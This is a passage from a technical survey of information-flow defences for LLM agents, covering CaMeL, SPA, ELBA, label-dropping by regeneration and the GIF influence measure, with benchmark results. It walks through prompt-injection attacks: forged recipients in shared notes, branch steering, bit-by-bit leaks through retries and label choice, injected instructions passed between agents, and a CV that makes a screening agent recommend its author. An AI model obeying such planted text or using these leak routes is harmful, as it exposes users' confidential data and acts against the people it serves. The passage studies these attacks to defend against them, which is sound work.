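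The program runs with the false address up to its last line, which would email the document to Carl without departing from the plan. Willison's original two-model design had this flaw, which he learned about from the CaMeL paper. CaMeL's tags let a policy stop the email in either of two ways. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients can use the tags to check that the address came from a file other people can edit. The software then asks Ana before sending the email, unless she has already approved the address. A policy that compares the recipient with the document's permitted readers blocks the email because the address belongs to neither Ana nor Bob.

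The tags don't show whether an address is correct. If Bob had written a new address of his own in the notes, it would carry the same source tag as Carl's forgery, and Ana would get the same question. She would need to know Bob's real address to answer it.

Bob could instead change the title in the notes to that of the discount memo, which only Ana and Ben may read. His address is genuine and perhaps already approved, so a check on the recipient alone would let the memo through, but the check on readers would block it. If Carl changed the title to that of an outdated contract that Bob may read, neither check would block the contract.

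### Branches, strict mode and side channels

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. But the plan can contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs, which they call branch steering. For example, if a program fetches the discount memo only when a customer asks for a discount, the customer decides whether that happens. A planner that prepares for more contingencies gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

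The choice of branch can also reveal a secret. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, a program emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if an account's balance exceeds a threshold. The address and the text are both constants, so a check on their tags alone would find nothing secret. CaMeL's strict mode adds the condition's tags to every step that runs because of it, so the interpreter blocks the email.

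*PolicySniff* (2026) describes two further side channels that the CaMeL paper analyses. An error that occurs only for certain secret values can end a program early, and an observer can notice the missing requests. Strict mode covers the paper's example of this. A program could also use a clock to time an operation whose length depends on a secret. CaMeL's interpreter prevents this by providing no clock, but an outside observer could still time the requests they receive.

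CaMeL's tracking misses some leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* shows that Fenton's demonstration also works on CaMeL. The interpreter doesn't update a variable's tags in a branch that the program skips, so an email that depends on the variable can reveal something about the balance. The planning model would have to write this pattern itself, since it doesn't read documents and an attacker therefore can't use one to insert the code.

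The same paper finds another leak outside the interpreter, where ordinary software reruns failed programs without tracking tags. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and enough attempts can leak the whole secret. CaMeL also has no proof that its tracking is complete, and its developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work.

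Strict mode itself seems to have little effect on how many tasks CaMeL completes. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with and without strict mode, and every pair of results was within 4% of each other. These small differences are weaker evidence than they appear, because without policies the extra tags have nothing to block, and with policies CaMeL completed so few tasks that strict mode could not lower the number much further.

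### Writing the policies and answering the questions

CaMeL's policies are Python functions. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, each function receives a proposed tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns permission or refusal with a reason. A developer can therefore write rules that a simple comparison of labels can't express, such as one that checks the source of a payment's recipient but ignores the source of its description. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and an error in any of them can let data through.

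Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden. They said that CaMeL had not solved prompt injection, and mentioned the strain of frequent approval requests. Willison was enthusiastic about the design but shared the worry. He said that even after two decades of working on application security, he had trouble thinking through security policies.

A policy function checks one call at a time, so it also can't easily express a rule about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires an agent to open a ticket for every incident and to resolve or escalate it before finishing. No single call violates that rule. Because the whole program exists before it runs, their extension, CaMeLoT, can translate it into a finite set of states and search every path through them for a violation.

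CaMeLoT can also save work by finding problems at the start. If isolating a computer from the network needs approval and the program never requests it, CaMeL would discover the problem only at the isolation step, after running all the earlier steps. CaMeLoT finds it before any of them run and shows the planning model the path that causes the problem, so that the model can repair the program. The method simplifies loops by assuming that they may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

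### What planning blind costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other groups support the security part of this claim. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without a defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL protecting each agent, but without policies, these rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so AgentDojo's fixed attacks may no longer be able to distinguish defended from undefended agents that use recent models. The group warns that this result does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods have broken every leading model tested in a large public competition.

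Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL for two reasons, as with FIDES. One reason is that CaMeL plans without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL, again with no policies, on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

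Most of the failures happened because the right next step depended on what a tool returned. An ordinary agent can respond to a result by making another call, but CaMeL can only follow paths that the planning model wrote in advance. For example, some AssetOpsBench agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period. CaMeL's program used the substitute data anyway, because the planning model had written it before the reply arrived and never saw that reply.

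A program can still extract the amount and the account from a bill and make one payment, but it can't follow whatever instructions a file contains, as some of AgentDojo's banking tasks require. The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance. CaMeL's developers, and later Peters-Gill and colleagues, had to add descriptions of these formats for every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

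The policies also reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. In the Slack tests by Zhou and colleagues, it completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks without policies, depending on the model, and only 4 to 6 with them. The drop was smaller on the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*, where the policies halved CaMeL's score.

CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, excluding tool documentation. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, the most of any defence in the comparison.

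The design also needs a capable planning model. In one attempt at a Slack task described in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, called the model 30 times and never ran a tool. Granite-4.2-8B returned no code. The quarantined model can be much weaker, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. As Willison notes, it could run on the user's computer, and the company that supplies the planning model would then see the request but none of the private data.

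### When one agent's data becomes another's request

CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request, which is a problem when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one queried a database and one sent messages. They asked the system to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. In the database, they hid an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

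The coordinating agent's program never changed. It fetched the applications, had a quarantined model summarise them, and inserted the summary into a request for the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The summary still contained the hidden instruction, and the messaging agent's planning model treated the whole text as its user's request. It wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the details to the attacker.

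All three agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but the data lost its untrusted tag when it became part of a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system of this kind has this weakness if it has more than one agent, at least one untrusted tool, and an agent that can pass on a tool's result in its instructions. Their remedy splits each message into an instruction and data. The planning model reads the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, while the data travels separately and keeps its tags. This stopped all the remaining attacks in their tests. On AssetOpsBench it lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

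### SPA: keeping the label until the next request

Data can cross the same kind of boundary between two requests to a single agent. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and remember its details, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. An attacker has written a false account number and a malicious instruction into the invoice. If the agent's memory puts Monday's invoice into Tuesday's planning context, planning first gives no protection, because the planner reads the malicious instruction before it starts writing the plan.

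SPA stores each result in three pieces:

- the value itself, such as the account number and the amount;
- its labels for secrecy and trust;
- a description of what the value represents, its format and the request that produced it.

Only the description goes to later planners. Monday's planner wrote that description before any tool ran, so the invoice's author had no influence on it. Tuesday's planner can use it to identify the stored invoice it needs and write a step that retrieves it. When that step runs, software restores the value with its original labels.

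A new request therefore starts out trusted even if the memory holds an entry like the one in the CoSnitch attack. Only the steps that use the stored value take on its labels.

SPA also checks the plan before anything runs. The planner doesn't write Python. It writes a list of steps in a much smaller language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, and repeat steps for each item in a collection. Tool arguments can't contain calculations, so every dependency is visible in the text of the plan. For each step, the checker computes

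label of step = label of the conditions it depends on ⊕ labels of its inputs

and compares the result with what the tool accepts. It checks both branches of every choice. A variable created inside a branch doesn't exist outside it, which rules out the skipped-branch leak found in CaMeL's variables.

For Tuesday's payment, the plan retrieves the invoice and passes its account number to the payment tool. The account number is untrusted, so the payment step is too. If the tool requires trusted inputs, the checker rejects the plan and the agent doesn't pay. The checker would reject the plan even if the invoice were genuine. SPA has no step for endorsing data, and it doesn't return a rejected plan to the planner for another attempt. Not retrying avoids the kind of leak found in CaMeL's retry loop, but the request fails without the agent asking the user anything. The user could still ask to see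 the invoice, check the account number and type it into a new request, because values in a request count as trusted.

### SPA's results

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They also rewrote each task as a conversation of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on results from earlier ones. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

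| Version of SPA | Tasks, one request | Attacks, one request | Tasks, several requests | Attacks, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels not enforced | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Labels enforced | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Labels not enforced, planner sees stored values | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Enforcing the labels reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. In the single-request test, the checker rejected about 53% of all plans, usually because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Even without enforcing the labels, planning first stopped all but four of the 949 attempted attacks. The 0.2% in the last column is probably too high, because AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

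Planners could usually find what they needed from the descriptions. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without enforcement and 89.9% with it. These rates fall to 80.1% and 73.4% if results that the earlier request failed to store count as misses. Hiding the values lowered the task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

The evidence that hiding stored values from planners improves security is much weaker. Showing planners the values raised the attack rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack wasn't written to lie dormant in memory and take effect later. The case for SPA's memory is therefore based on its design, and nobody has yet measured how well it withstands an attacker who targets it. The test also included no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much of the 47% failure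 rate without enforcement was due to planning first and how much to the small model.

An optional mode also hides the names and descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, since a malicious supplier could put instructions in them. The planner writes its plan using imagined tools, and another model matches them to real ones. Matching failed in about three-quarters of the runs, and the agent completed only 14.1% of the single-request tasks even with label enforcement off.

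### Moving the checks into the programming language

CaMeL and SPA each needed a purpose-built checker for model-written programs, and CaMeL's has known gaps. Programming-language researchers have spent decades building similar checkers for programs that people write and proving them correct. Zhou and colleagues had a model write its programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies the effects it may have, such as reading a file or contacting a website. Their system, ELBA, runs only programs that pass the type check.

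In the first example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may add only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted`, which can be obtained only by fetching an entry from DBLP. The model can sort and filter entries freely, but a program that writes an invented entry fails the type check. Across 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

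ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library with published proofs, for information-flow control. LIO keeps a current label for the running program, much like ADEPT-50's high-water mark, and blocks any write that the label forbids. It can also run part of a program separately and return the result as a sealed, labelled value. The main program can pass this value on without opening it, as with a variable in FIDES.

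This reproduces the split between a planning model and a quarantined one, but ELBA doesn't fix the plan in advance. A program can read some data and then call the model again to write the next program, which has to pass the same type check. A model that has read untrusted text also keeps its tools, and LIO blocks only the calls not allowed under the current label. For instance, the model could search a second website after reading the first if the policy allows searches in an untrusted context.

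Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, with no attacks:

| Model | CaMeL, no policies | ELBA, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 14 | 4 | 8 |

With policies, ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL with every model, and its lead was similar under attack. Some of the lead may come from the policies, because the researchers wrote new ones for ELBA based on its current label. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again as data arrives.

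The standard attacks all failed against every model under both systems, even without policies, so the group simulated a worse case. Whenever a model received text containing an injection, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, leaving it only the attacker's instructions to follow. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attempts against each model succeeded with them. ELBA still completed between 40% and 48% of the users' tasks.

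Other groups have built the checks into a programming language in different ways. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses Scala, whose compiler can confirm before a program runs that a function applied to secret data can't print it, save it or send it anywhere. CaMeL's interpreter checks the program as it runs, and doesn't let the planning model define its own functions. *The LLMbda Calculus* defines a new language and proves a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that models write. Endorsement is an explicit command in this language, so a reviewer can search for it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent using this language, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

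None of these languages changes the worst-case label of a model's answer. If Ana's assistant used ELBA, LIO would still give her draft reply the labels of all three documents.

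## Dropping the labels of inputs the answer did not need

If a model can give nearly the same answer without a confidential memo, software can remove the memo, have the model answer again, and ignore the memo when labeling the new answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, and six of them also worked on FIDES. Costa and colleagues (2025) write in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that FIDES could use the method to give answers less strict labels, but they left it out for simplicity.

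The new answer is still labeled with the join of the labels of everything the model read while writing it, but this label is lower because the model read less.

In the group's example, a user asks how to install a program called foobar. A web search returns a trusted page and an untrusted page that recommend the same installation command. Joining the pages' labels makes the answer untrusted, so a tool that accepts only trusted commands would not run the command, even though the trusted page alone supports the same answer.

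### Testing whether the answer needed a document

To decide whether a smaller context supports an answer "nearly as well", the group uses perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. At each step of an answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To score an existing answer of n tokens, software takes the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the tokens actually in it and computes

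perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means a less surprising answer.

The group defines an answer's utility as its perplexity with a minus sign in front. A less strict label is acceptable if utility falls by no more than a tolerance λ when the software removes every document that the label doesn't allow. In terms of perplexity, the condition is

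perplexity without the removed documents − perplexity with all documents ≤ λ

Both terms score the same answer, the one that the model wrote with the whole context.

Suppose the answer about foobar has a perplexity of 4.0 with both pages, and the tolerance λ is 0.5. Without the untrusted page, the perplexity rises to 4.2. This increase of 0.2 is within the tolerance, so the software can drop the page and its label. If only the untrusted page had contained the command, the perplexity without that page might have been 9.0. An increase of 5.0 exceeds the tolerance, so the software would keep the page and the answer would remain untrusted.

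The test shows whether the remaining documents support the answer, not where the model got it. The model may have copied the command from the untrusted page, but the test would still drop that page's label because the trusted page contains the same command. Other methods try to measure each page's influence on the answer inside the model.

### Searching labels instead of subsets

A context of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to test when n is large. Since the purpose is to find a better label, the software only needs to test one subset for each candidate label, containing every document whose label permits flow to it. If a search returns ten pages, each either trusted or untrusted, there are 1,024 subsets, but the only alternative to test is the set of all trusted pages. A smaller set of trusted pages would have the same label but less information.

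With more labels, the search starts from the join of the whole context and moves down to the next less strict labels. It continues below each label that passes the test and abandons the branch when one fails. The software always compares a candidate with the full context, so several small losses can't add up to a large one.

Ana's reply to her customer shows how this works when the labels have no single order. The perplexities are invented, and λ is again 0.5:

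| Documents kept | Permitted readers | Integrity | Perplexity of first draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Ana | Untrusted | 4.0 | Starting point |
| Price list and email | Ana, the customer | Untrusted | 4.2 | Passes |
| Price list only | Everyone | Trusted | 9.0 | Fails |
| Price list and memo | Ana, Ben | Trusted | 8.8 | Fails |

The draft depends on the email but hardly on the memo, so the software has the model write a new reply from the price list and the email. Under FIDES, the planner could get the same result only by deciding beforehand that the draft didn't need the memo.

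Sometimes two labels pass and neither is less strict than the other. If the model could have produced the reply with either the memo or the email removed, one label would have let the customer read it and the other would have let Ben read it. The search returns both labels, and the application has to choose between them.

### When an extra document makes the answer worse

The search can safely abandon a branch after one failure only if adding documents never reduces utility. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the search finds every acceptable label that has no other acceptable label below it, where lower labels are less strict. They acknowledge that the assumption often fails for real models, because an irrelevant or misleading document can lead a model away from the right answer.

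For example, suppose a context contains public, internal and secret documents. An internal document gives an outdated figure, and a secret one corrects it. The right answer might have a perplexity of 4.0 with all the documents, 6.0 without the secret document, and 4.3 with the public documents alone. The search tries the internal label first and stops because perplexity rises by 2.0. It never tests the public label, which would have passed, so the answer stays secret unnecessarily, though nothing leaks.

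An attacker can make the label stricter than necessary by adding distracting text to an untrusted page. If the text changes the model's first answer to one that the trusted pages don't support, the label stays untrusted, and the software blocks an action that the trusted pages alone would have justified. Siddiqui and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### Writing the answer again

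Once the software has chosen a label, it runs the model again on the remaining documents. It discards the first answer and returns the second.

Returning the first draft would be unsafe because the test tolerates small changes, and a small change can reveal a secret. Suppose the hidden line in the hostile customer's email makes the model close a 100-token first draft with "Kind regards" because the memo allows more than 20% off. Removing the memo might make the word "Kind" a hundred times less likely and leave the other 99 tokens as they were. Perplexity averages over the whole draft, so it rises only from 4.0 to about 4.2, and the software drops the memo's label. If the software then sent the first draft, the closing would reveal that the memo allows more than 20% off. The model writes the second draft without seeing the memo, so the closing can't depend on what the memo says.

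This protection holds even if the perplexity test is wrong. If a mistake or an attack made the software drop a document that the answer needed, the second answer would be worse, but its text would still come only from documents that its label allows. Any other way of choosing the documents would give the same protection. *RTBAS* (2025), for instance, describes an agent defence in which either a second language model or a trained neural network selects the parts of the context that matter for the next step, and software masks the rest.

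Regeneration resembles secure multi-execution, an older technique that Devriese and Piessens introduced for conventional programs. As *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains, it runs a program once for each security level. With two levels, one run receives only public input and produces the public output, while the other receives all the input and produces the secret output. The public output can't depend on secrets because the run that produced it didn't receive them, which is why *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) can guarantee noninterference.

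Siddiqui and colleagues point out that regeneration also lets a trusted source endorse untrusted information by repeating it. If a university's IT administrator confirms an installation command that first appeared on an untrusted page, the software can answer from the confirmation alone. Text that someone pastes unchecked into a trusted document gets the same endorsement. Unlabeled documents can take the strictest label, the opposite of the default in Microsoft's Agent Framework.

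The method also only computes labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticises it for not enforcing any privacy checks. A complete system would need policies like those in FIDES to act on the labels before each tool call.

### What the choice of label reveals

The text of the second answer depends only on the documents that remain, but the software examined all the documents before deciding to release it, so this decision can be an implicit flow. Siddiqui and colleagues' guarantee covers the text of the answer, but they don't discuss what the choice of label might reveal.

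The hostile customer could exploit it by changing the hidden line. Suppose the company's software automatically sends any reply that the customer may read and holds the rest for Ana. The new line asks the assistant to copy the whole memo into the reply if the memo allows more than 20% off. There are two possible outcomes:

- **The memo allows it.** The first draft contains the memo's text, which is very surprising without the memo. The test fails, the label still admits only Ana, and the software holds the reply.
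- **The memo doesn't allow it.** The first draft is an ordinary reply that hardly needs the memo. The test passes, and the software sends a second draft at once.

The customer receives no words from the memo, but learns whether the discount exceeds 20% from whether a quick reply arrives. By choosing each threshold after seeing the previous result, the customer can find any whole-number percentage from 0 to 31 with five such emails. The attack depends on the model following the hidden line, and a guarantee has to allow for that behaviour.

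Researchers who work on conventional programs have long known that a label can carry information. Hriţcu, Greenberg and colleagues (2013), in *All Your IFCException Are Belong To Us*, describe a program that always returns the same empty value but labels it "high" or "top" depending on a secret bit. Anyone who can see the label, or can see whether a later step fails because of it, learns the bit. Their remedy is to choose the label before the program reads any secrets.

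*On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) gives each changeable label a label of its own, which records how secret the label itself is. Under a similar rule, the decision about Ana's reply would be as secret as the memo, because the software made that decision by comparing drafts with and without the memo. The software could show Ana the decision, but it couldn't let the decision determine whether the customer receives a reply.

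Choosing the label in advance also works for language models. If it is known beforehand that a reply is for the customer, the software can leave out the memo, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that their search is then unnecessary. The software could also follow secure multi-execution and always write two replies: one for the customer from the price list and the email, and one for Ana from all three documents. The customer's reply would be sent regardless of what the memo contained.

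The search is most useful when nobody knows yet where an answer will go. The group's examples are an assistant that saves answers for reuse and an email that people later forward to others. Choosing one label in advance is harder in these cases, so avoiding the leak would mean preparing a separate answer for every label that might later be needed.

Retrieval can create a second leak, because the software selects documents before it considers their labels. Suppose it retrieves the five passages that best match a question, and two of them are secret. The second run then has three public passages instead of the five it would have had without the secret documents, so the public answer may differ. With trust labels, an attacker could fill the search results with untrusted pages and push out a trusted page that the second answer needed. Searching separately among the documents permitted for each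 label would prevent both problems.

These leaks matter less in a system such as FIDES, whose guarantee of explicit secrecy already permits implicit flows. A system that guarantees noninterference would have to close the leaks to use the method.

### Two versions and a baseline

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023. One has 7 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion.

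The main version puts the retrieved documents in the prompt, as most assistants do, and removes some of them to test a label. The second version uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which keeps the documents out of the prompt. At each step, this model looks in the retrieved documents for passages similar to the text so far and notes which token came next in each. It then mixes these findings with an ordinary prediction made without any documents:

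p = γ × p(from the documents) + (1 − γ) × p(from the model alone)

The number γ sets the weight of the documents and is 0.5 in the test reported below. To try a different label, the software recalculates only the first part, so it doesn't have to run the language model again.

The baseline, called introspection, is to ask the model which documents influenced its answer. Alone, this offers no guarantee, because an untrusted page could contain instructions to name only trusted sources.

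### Finding the right records

The first dataset contains 128 invented records of social security numbers and dates of birth, and each record has its own label. Every question comes with 14 records, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations of labels. Some questions have several correct combinations. For instance, a question might be answerable either from records A, B and C or from A and D. An exact match means finding all the minimal combinations and no others.

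| Method | Exact match, smaller model | Exact match, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents from the prompt | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour version | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| Model's own prediction | 1.6% | 12.7% |

The first row represents 55 of 64 questions. It includes an extra step that discards labels whose documents contribute little on average. Without that step, the score was about 81%. The baseline might do better with a different prompt, and the group describes its results as a lower bound.

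### News articles and a misleading average

The second dataset pairs 240 high-integrity articles with 240 low-integrity articles on similar topics. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions and answers about them. The high-integrity article was enough to answer 647 of the questions, so the software could improve on the join for those. The tests used both a search that always found the necessary articles and a realistic one that sometimes missed them.

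| Search | Model | Exact label | Label improved, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Smaller | 74.7% | 56.7% |
| Perfect | Larger | 73.5% | 39.3% |
| Realistic | Smaller | 63.8% | 49.8% |
| Realistic | Larger | 64.5% | 39.9% |

Siddiqui and colleagues summarise their results as an exact label in at least 75% of cases and an improved label in at least 50% on all datasets. Their results table supports this only for the smaller model with a perfect search, and only after rounding.

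A system that always used the join would have had an exact-label score of 81%, higher than any row in the table, because it would have been wrong only on the 647 questions. With the smaller model and perfect search, the method correctly improved about 367 labels, but its overall score implies that it also gave around 600 answers a label that was too permissive.

Because the answer is regenerated, each of those 600 errors would leave the user with an answer written without a source it needed, rather than leak data. The join keeps the full answer but restricts where it can go. Which is better depends on whether a poor answer or a blocked one does more harm, and the exact-label score doesn't measure either harm.

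Accuracy fell sharply when the tolerance λ was much too high or too low. The best value was considerably higher for the news articles than for the records, so a developer would have to tune λ for each kind of task.

### Agent conversations

The third dataset is the closest to an agent's work, but it is small. The group wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searches the web, a mailbox or a calendar and gets results of high or low integrity. In 20 of them, the high-integrity results were enough for the answer. The table shows how many of those 20 labels each method improved, with λ set at 0.2:

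| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents from the prompt | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Model's own prediction | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The abstract of Siddiqui and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reports a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. This figure comes from the first row, which compares the method with the join of all inputs, not with the model's own predictions. For the larger model, the method and the model's own predictions differed by only three conversations, which could easily be chance. Those predictions improved greatly with model size, so the gap may be even smaller for more recent models.

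The method gave too permissive a label in one conversation with the smaller model and two with the larger. Siddiqui and colleagues traced almost all the errors to a poor first answer from the model. When they scored the correct answer from the dataset instead, the method made no mistakes. For the other two datasets, they used the correct answer from the start, so those results leave out errors that a real system would make.

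The group also measured how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the low-integrity source hardly changed the score when the source was unnecessary. When it was necessary, the score fell by 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger.

None of the datasets contained prompt injections. The guarantee about the second answer's text doesn't depend on testing with them, but the results don't measure how often an attacker could keep a label strict or make the software drop a useful document.

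### Extra computation

With two labels, the software scores one alternative and, if it passes, writes one new answer. The number of tests is at most the number of labels, which can double with each document if every document has its own label, as in the records dataset. The nearest-neighbour version needs only one extra run of the language model to choose a label, but it was much less accurate.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. If the software places documents at the end of the prompt with the strictest last, it can remove them from the end and reuse its calculations for everything before them. It can also stop scoring a candidate as soon as the loss exceeds λ. Since the smaller model chose labels about as well as the larger one on the records, a company could use a small model to choose the documents and a large one to write the answer.

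## GIF and NeuroTaint: measuring how much an input influenced the output

Removing documents and regenerating the answer determines only whether each label stays on the answer. Other researchers keep the original answer and estimate how much information from each document reached it. They draw on quantitative information flow, a branch of information-flow control that measures a leak by how much an output reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret.

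### Counting a leak in bits

The usual measure is mutual information, written I(X; Y) for a secret X and an output Y. It is the uncertainty about X before anyone sees Y, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Entropy measures the uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible values of the secret, and p is the probability of each.

Take the hostile customer whose hidden line makes the assistant choose between "Kind regards" and "Best wishes" according to whether the discount memo allows more than 20% off. Suppose the customer starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The closing then reveals more or less depending on how reliably the model follows the hidden line:

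| How often the closing matches the memo | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A strict join gives the reply the memo's label in all four rows. A system that could measure the leak might release the reply in the last row and perhaps the third.

For a real memo, this calculation would require a list of every text the memo might have contained, with the probability of each and the model's output for each, and nobody has such a list.

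### Nudging the input

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) replace this question with one that a computer can answer. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, measures how much the output reveals about a small random change to the input.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF adds a small random amount to each number in the embeddings of one passage of the context and leaves everything else unchanged. It then tries to measure the mutual information between those random amounts and the next token. If the random amounts hardly change the model's choice of token, the token reveals little about them.

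Even this would take too long to compute exactly, because it involves averaging the model's behaviour over all possible nudges. GIF uses the Jacobian instead, which is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one output score changes when one input number changes slightly, where the scores determine how likely the model is to choose each token. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the slopes at the actual input.
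2. Weight them by the current probabilities of the tokens, since a slightly higher score for a hopeless token changes almost nothing.
3. Find the independent directions in which the passage can be nudged, and the strength λᵢ with which each direction moves the token probabilities.
4. Compute the score

GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ sets the typical size of the nudges. The score is the exact mutual information of a simpler system that has the same slopes everywhere and adds standard random noise to its output.

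The main example for GIF is an agent that screens job applicants. Trusted instructions require five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV also contains an instruction to recommend the candidate regardless and offer a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the injected instruction. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow from that instruction into the recommendation, 27 from the trusted criteria and 16 from the rest of the context. A strict tracker would report only that the recommendation depended on an untrusted CV, which is true of every recommendation the agent makes.

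These bits measure how visible the nudges are, and they grow with τ. The 82 bits can therefore be compared with the 27 and the 16, but they don't mean that someone could recover 82 bits of the CV from the recommendation.

### What "locally sound" leaves out

Štorek and colleagues proved a bound on the method and checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The theorem states that

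true information about the nudges ≤ GIF + a remainder

and that the remainder shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. It assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the actual input, so that the error in treating it as a straight line grows no faster than the square of the nudge. The Lean proof certifies the mathematics under that assumption. It doesn't verify any particular model, as the group points out.

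The word "locally" excludes a lot, as an invented example shows. Let the number x represent the memo, with x = 1 if the memo allows more than 20% off and x = 0 otherwise. Suppose the model's score for "Kind regards" exceeds its score for "Best wishes" by 20x − 10. Set τ to 0.01, so that a typical nudge is about 0.1.

| x | Probability of "Kind regards" | GIF score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (memo doesn't allow it) | 0.00005 | 0.00013 bits |
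| 0.5 (no such memo) | 0.5 | 0.5 bits |
| 1 (memo allows it) | 0.99995 | 0.00013 bits |

The closing reveals almost the entire bit, because the two possible memos nearly always produce different closings. But GIF gives both memos a score close to zero. Near each memo, the model assigns such high probability to one closing that a small change to the memo can't change the choice. The theorem still holds, because it covers small changes to one memo, not the difference between two memos. Differences between real texts are always jumps of this kind, since no wording lies halfway between "20%" and "30%".

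The remainder can also exceed the score. At x = 1, the true information about nudges of this size is about 0.0009 bits, seven times the score. The two figures converge only as τ gets smaller, and the theorem doesn't establish how small τ must be for a given model.

### Labelling, tracking and deciding

A working system based on GIF has three parts. The first labels each token as public or confidential, or as trusted or untrusted, using simple rules. The second scores the influence of earlier tokens whenever the model writes a token that matters for security, such as part of a tool call. The third, the declassifier, decides whether to allow the action.

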